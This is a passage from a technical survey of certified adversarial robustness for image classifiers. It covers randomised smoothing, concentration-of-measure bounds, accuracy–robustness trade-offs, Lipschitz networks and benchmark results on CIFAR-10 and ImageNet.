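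The explanation is geometric. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance ε from x. A perturbation changes the label only if it moves x by at least ε in the one direction that points straight at the boundary. A random perturbation of length δ in n dimensions typically moves only about δ/√n in that direction. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

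½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072. With δ = 5ε, the chance that a random sample finds the adversarial example is below 10⁻²⁷, so no feasible number of samples would find it. An attacker who follows the gradient can find it almost immediately. In the experiments, noise found adversarial examples more often than this formula predicts, probably because real boundaries are not flat, but it still missed most of the vulnerable images.

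*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification, which determines whether the set of failures is empty, from sampling, which estimates the set's probability. A failure set with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ is negligible if the perturbation is random, but an attacker needs only one perturbation in it. A guarantee can therefore cover most inputs instead of all of them when the inputs arise naturally, but it must cover every perturbation when an adversary chooses the perturbation.

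Sutton and colleagues argue that their result also counts against certifying robustness by adding noise. They are right if the aim is to certify the original classifier. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies only the smoothed classifier, and its proof covers every perturbation within the radius.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

A deployed system can avoid generalising from a dataset by computing a certificate for each input it receives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes this as the standard use of a certificate. The system uses the prediction if the certificate reaches the required radius and abstains otherwise.

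The input x̃ that a system receives may already be an altered version of some original x. If the adversary moved it by at most ε, then x lies within ε of x̃. A certificate of radius ε at x̃ therefore proves that the classifier gives x the same label, even though the system never receives x. For some threats, the certificate has to cover the reverse of the attack. If an adversary can insert words into a text, for example, the certifier has to check deletions.

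The certificate doesn't show whether anyone altered the input, and it gives no protection against changes larger than its radius. Suppose a classifier reports the sign of a number and abstains when the certified radius is below 0.75. If an adversary moves 1 to 0.25, the classifier abstains because the radius there is only 0.25, but moving 1 to −2 produces a certified "negative" because the radius there is 2. The abstention can also be harmful, since an attacker may only want the system to stop answering.

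A certified answer can also be wrong without any attack. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues used randomised smoothing to certify 70.06% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% of all images were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified answers was wrong.

Each of those certificates took 2,000 runs of the network, including 50 to choose the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this to 51 by replacing the certificate with a test. A prediction passes if the network's score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using 200 to 500 unlabelled images, for which they also compute the full certificate. They aim for at most 5% of future inputs to have a prediction that passes the test but is changed by an adversary.

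To allow for the adversary, they calibrate the test to a stricter false-approval rate. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the smoothing formula gives a rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) = 2.7%. The test approved 56.11% of images, with an estimated false-approval rate of 2.29%. At a radius of 0.75, the stricter rate falls to 0.08%, and 500 images are too few to establish a rate that low.

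This saving again requires the assumptions behind dataset guarantees. The calibration images must come from the same distribution as the original, unaltered inputs and must not have been used to train the network. The 5% limit is an average, so particular classes can exceed it. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs if the distribution changes, but the operator of a system under attack may not know which recent inputs are unaltered.

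## Whether stronger guarantees cost accuracy

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with two loss functions. One loss gave an ordinary accuracy of 93.2%, and the other gave a certified accuracy of 61.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Researchers disagree about the cause of such gaps. Some think that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, at least on some data. Others think that classifiers with both exist, but that current training methods and loose bounds keep us from finding them.

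### Data on which the two goals conflict

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* describes the best-known example of an inherent conflict, which comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label is −1 or 1. The first feature usually equals the label, but has the opposite sign in a small share of cases. Every other feature is Gaussian, with a mean of r for one class and −r for the other.

Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 783 others with r = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the others' average matches the label 99.7% of the time, but an adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can shift each of their means from 0.1 to −0.1, which lowers the accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on such data any classifier with high accuracy without an attack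 has low accuracy under attack.

The example depends on a large perturbation and on overlapping classes. A Gaussian feature can take any value, so some inputs could have come from either class. Whether classes of photographs overlap in this way is an empirical question.

### Concentration of measure

A more general argument uses the error region, the set of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set with moderate probability lies close to almost every point, a property called concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that on such data, a classifier with even a 1% error rate has errors close to almost every input.

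Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie further than b from a set with a probability of at least one half. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs further than b from every error would have a probability of at least one half, and the whole error region would lie further than b from them, which contradicts the definition of α(b). Applying the definition again to the inputs within b of an error shows that at most α(b₂) of the probability lies further than b + b₂ from every error.

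In a random string of n bits, the number of 1s has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The error region whose neighbourhood grows most slowly is a ball around one string, such as all strings with few 1s. If this region has a probability of 1%, its strings have at least 2.33 standard deviations fewer 1s than average, so a typical string is about 1.17√n flips away from it. Diochnos and colleagues prove that for large n, this many flips raise the error rate of any classifier from 1% to 50%, and twice as many raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, reaching 50% takes 117 flips, or 1.2% of the input.

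Gaussian data behave similarly. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the error region has probability p, the points within an ℓ2 distance ε of that region have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε). Perturbations of length up to 2.33 therefore raise the error rate from 1% to at least 50% in any number of dimensions. This length is small compared with that of a typical input, which is 28 in 784 dimensions. The bound has the same form as the formula for randomised smoothing because flat boundaries are the extreme case in both.

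According to these theorems, an imperfect classifier must be accurate to be robust, so they don't show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For example, to keep the error rate at 1% under perturbations of length 1, a classifier of Gaussian data needs an ordinary error rate of at most 0.04%. The theorems place no limit on a perfect classifier, because it has no error region.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derive a limit that applies even to perfect classifiers, because they count any change of label as a failure. They assume that a generator turns d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that it is smooth. In the simplest case, the generator is L-Lipschitz. If no class has more than half the probability, the share of images with a radius of at most η is at least

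1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L, this is 83%, because most Gaussian points lie within a distance of 2 of some other class and the generator stretches that distance by at most L. If L = 1 and images have a typical length of √d, the perturbation has length 2, while a typical image has length 10 for d = 100 and length 100 for d = 10,000.

The limit applies to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input. The theorem's assumptions may therefore not hold for photographs, in which case it doesn't rule out classifying them robustly.

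They also estimated the limit using a generator trained on CIFAR-10. At least a quarter of the generator's images must have a radius of no more than 10% of the image's length. The corresponding radius was 0.2% for an adversarially trained network, a fiftieth of the limit, and 0.02% for an ordinary network of the same type. Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust but raised its error rate from 3.9% to 16.0%. The theorem doesn't explain this loss of accuracy at such small perturbations.

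### Are real images concentrated?

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real datasets for error regions that grow slowly when expanded by ε. They fixed the share of images in the region and tried to minimise the share within ε of it. If such a region exists, a classifier could have that error rate and still be robust, even if nobody knows how to train it.

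Their regions were the space outside a collection of boxes. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used flat boundaries instead and found regions that grow much more slowly. For example, a classifier might be wrong on exactly the darkest 5% of images. An adversary can push an image into that region only by darkening it enough overall, and a small change to each pixel does this for few images. The last two columns give the share of test points that lie in the region or within ε of it.

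| Data | Error rate | ε (ℓ∞) | 2019 method | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian, 784 dimensions | 5% | 1 | 89.8% | 26.4% |

The exact answer for the Gaussian data is 26.0%, so the newer method detects concentration where it exists. It finds very little on CIFAR-10, where a classifier with 5% error could be right on 93.7% of images under attack at 8/255, well above what any trained network achieves. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of image classifiers' vulnerability.

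I think this is right about concentration, but 93.7% may be too optimistic as a target. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores labels. No trained network makes all its mistakes on dark images. Allowing only error regions that a real classifier might have can only raise the smallest possible growth, and so can only lower the limit on robustness.

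### How far apart differently labelled images are

A classifier can be correct on a whole dataset and robust to perturbations of size up to ε only if differently labelled points are more than 2ε apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the distances between such points in ℓ∞ on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

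| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

Every value in the last column is above the usual ε, though not by much for SVHN. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images because they were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

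The choice of radius still matters, because at 0.4, the radius at which Tramèr and colleagues examined their MNIST model, no classifier can be both correct and robust on every training image. The measurements are also less informative for ℓ2. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the ℓ2 distance is at least 0.212, and half of that is below the common ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The true ℓ2 distances are probably much larger, because different photographs differ in many pixels.

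The paper then proves that if the classes themselves, not just the sampled images, are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier scores each class by the input's distance to it divided by r, which gives the scores a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, and picks the class with the lowest score.

To find out why trained networks don't come close to this, the paper compared several training methods. The methods that produced the most robust networks also produced the smoothest ones near the data, but these networks did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. The paper concludes that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

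### A global bound can certify what local bounds certify

Leino and colleagues prove that, on a finite dataset, a global Lipschitz bound need not reduce accuracy compared with local bounds, even though it also restricts the network where there is no data. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score f, and a local Lipschitz bound certifies radius ε at every point of a finite set S. Then there is another score g that gives the same labels on S, and a single global bound on g certifies radius ε at every point of S.

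The construction starts from the Voronoi diagram of S, which divides the input space into cells by grouping inputs that share the same nearest data point. Each cell gets the label of its data point, and the decision boundary consists of the faces between cells with different labels. The absolute value of g(x) is the distance from x to this boundary, and the sign of g(x) gives the label. The slope of g is 1 everywhere, so its local and global Lipschitz constants are the same.

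This is the nearest-neighbour classifier from the section on uniform robustness. It is robust at ε on S whenever differently labelled points are more than 2ε apart. The local certificates guarantee that separation, so every data point is more than ε from the boundary.

We can try this on the four points −2, −0.5, 1 and 3 from the comparison of definitions, where the first two are "negative". The Voronoi boundary is at 0.25, halfway between −0.5 and 1. The new score has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and certifies radii of 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.75 at the four points. In the earlier comparison, the global certificate at 1 shrank to 0.02 when the score had a slope of 50 far from the data.

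The theorem doesn't help us find such a network by training. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even if training finds a network with a small global constant, the bound we can compute may be too loose to show it. A more basic problem is that g only compares raw pixels, which is a poor way to recognise new photographs. Still, global bounds have worked well in practice. Leino and colleagues reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at the large ℓ2 radius of 1.58, several points better than all earlier methods.

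### Networks can approximate any stable classifier

In theory, neural networks can represent robust classifiers, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the difficulty (Liu and Hansen, 2025, *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*). Liu and Hansen define the class stability of a classifier as the integral of its pointwise radius over the input domain, and count leaving the domain as a change of label. For example, if inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the label is the input's sign, the radius at x is the smaller of |x| and 1 − |x|, and the class stability is 0.5.

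For any bounded and closed domain, they prove two results:

- For any ε > 0, a network with one hidden layer can match the target classifier at every point further than ε from its decision boundary.
- A network can have a class stability as close as we like to the target's (or higher), match it on any finite list of points with positive radii, and disagree with it only on a set of arbitrarily small volume.

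The second result is weaker for images than it sounds. Natural images probably fill almost none of the space of possible pixel grids, so a set of tiny volume could contain nearly all those not on the list. Class stability is also a total over the domain, so it can be high even if some inputs have tiny radii. The first result avoids both problems but may require an enormous network.

Liu and Hansen also stress that a network can exist without being computable. Mathematicians have proved that, for some problems, suitable networks exist but no algorithm can compute them beyond a certain accuracy. It is not known whether this happens for image classification.

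### Robust learning can fail on well-separated data

Prach and Lampert accept that accurate and robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be both. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they argue that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, but in Prach and Lampert's example the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

The proof uses a simple construction. The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are each −1 or 1 at random. The label, also −1 or 1, is a fixed but arbitrary function of those coordinates. The last coordinate is the label times a tiny number δ. An accurate classifier only has to read the sign of the last coordinate. But an adversary can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires seeing nearly every combination of the first d − 1 coordinates.

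With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. Yet a perfectly robust classifier exists for every radius below 1, and any two inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart. Separation between classes is therefore not evidence that robust learning is feasible.

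CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components (directions ordered by how much the images vary along them) and trained ordinary networks on some of the components.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

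Directions with almost no variance are very useful for ordinary classification, but a robust classifier can't rely on them because a small perturbation can overwrite them. When Prach and Lampert kept the first 16 components and all those after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% but robust accuracy was only 35%.

### Certified accuracy in current models

The table gives recent results for the main kinds of certificate, with one uncertified result for comparison. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

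| Method | Dataset | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network (SLL) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | above 73.3% | above 64.8% |
| Lipschitz network (AOL) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| Lipschitz network (BRONet) | Tiny ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| Training with interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 60% | at least 40% |
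| Training with interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 40% | at least 25% |
| Randomised smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | at least 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 74% | none (74% under attack) |

The Lipschitz figures come from Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt beat the earlier networks on every measure except certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10. The smoothing figure is from Zargarbashi and colleagues.

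The interval figures are only minimums that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) required networks to meet before it compared training methods. At 8/255, plain interval training was among the best methods when ordinary accuracy took priority over certified accuracy. Two refinements were better for certified accuracy: SABR, which computes bounds on a smaller box inside the ball, and MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with a loss on attacked images.

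Rows with different norms are not comparable. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The uncertified 74% that Brau and colleagues report as the best result under attack therefore applies to a much larger perturbation than the 64.8% above it. Only the interval row at 8/255 has the same norm and radius as the 74% result.

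### Where the gap comes from

Loose bounds explain almost all of the gap for networks not trained to be certifiable, such as the CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz bound of 12 million. Training against a bound makes it tighter but can reduce accuracy. For example, interval arithmetic ignores the fact that neurons share inputs, so interval training discourages cancellation between quantities in the network, even where this would help classification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that this loose method is nevertheless at the core of all the recent leading certified training methods.

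For Lipschitz networks, looseness seems to matter much less. On the MNIST network of Tobler and colleagues, it accounted for at most 1.72 percentage points. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at an ℓ2 radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. So neither the bound nor the architecture prevents robustness on the training set. The same network did much worse on test images, which suggests that generalisation is the main problem. The training result shows that the network's size isn't what limits it on those 50,000 images, but doesn't prove that a network of that size could be robust on all natural images.

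The training objective determines how a network balances accuracy and robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* varies a temperature in the loss of a Lipschitz network to favour one or the other, which does not remove the trade-off. Longer training helps, but Prach and Lampert found that it helped much less than extra data and that the benefit levelled off.

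Doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. If that continued, going from 64.8% to 90% would take five doublings, or 1.6 million images. It would probably take more, since the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Artificial images can partly substitute for real ones. Brau and colleagues report that images from diffusion models have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy.

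The uncertified record of 74% used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted to such models predicts a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. Better bounds wouldn't reduce the computation needed, because these networks have no certificates. Certified networks are likely to face the same obstacle unless someone finds a way to learn robustly with much less data or computation.
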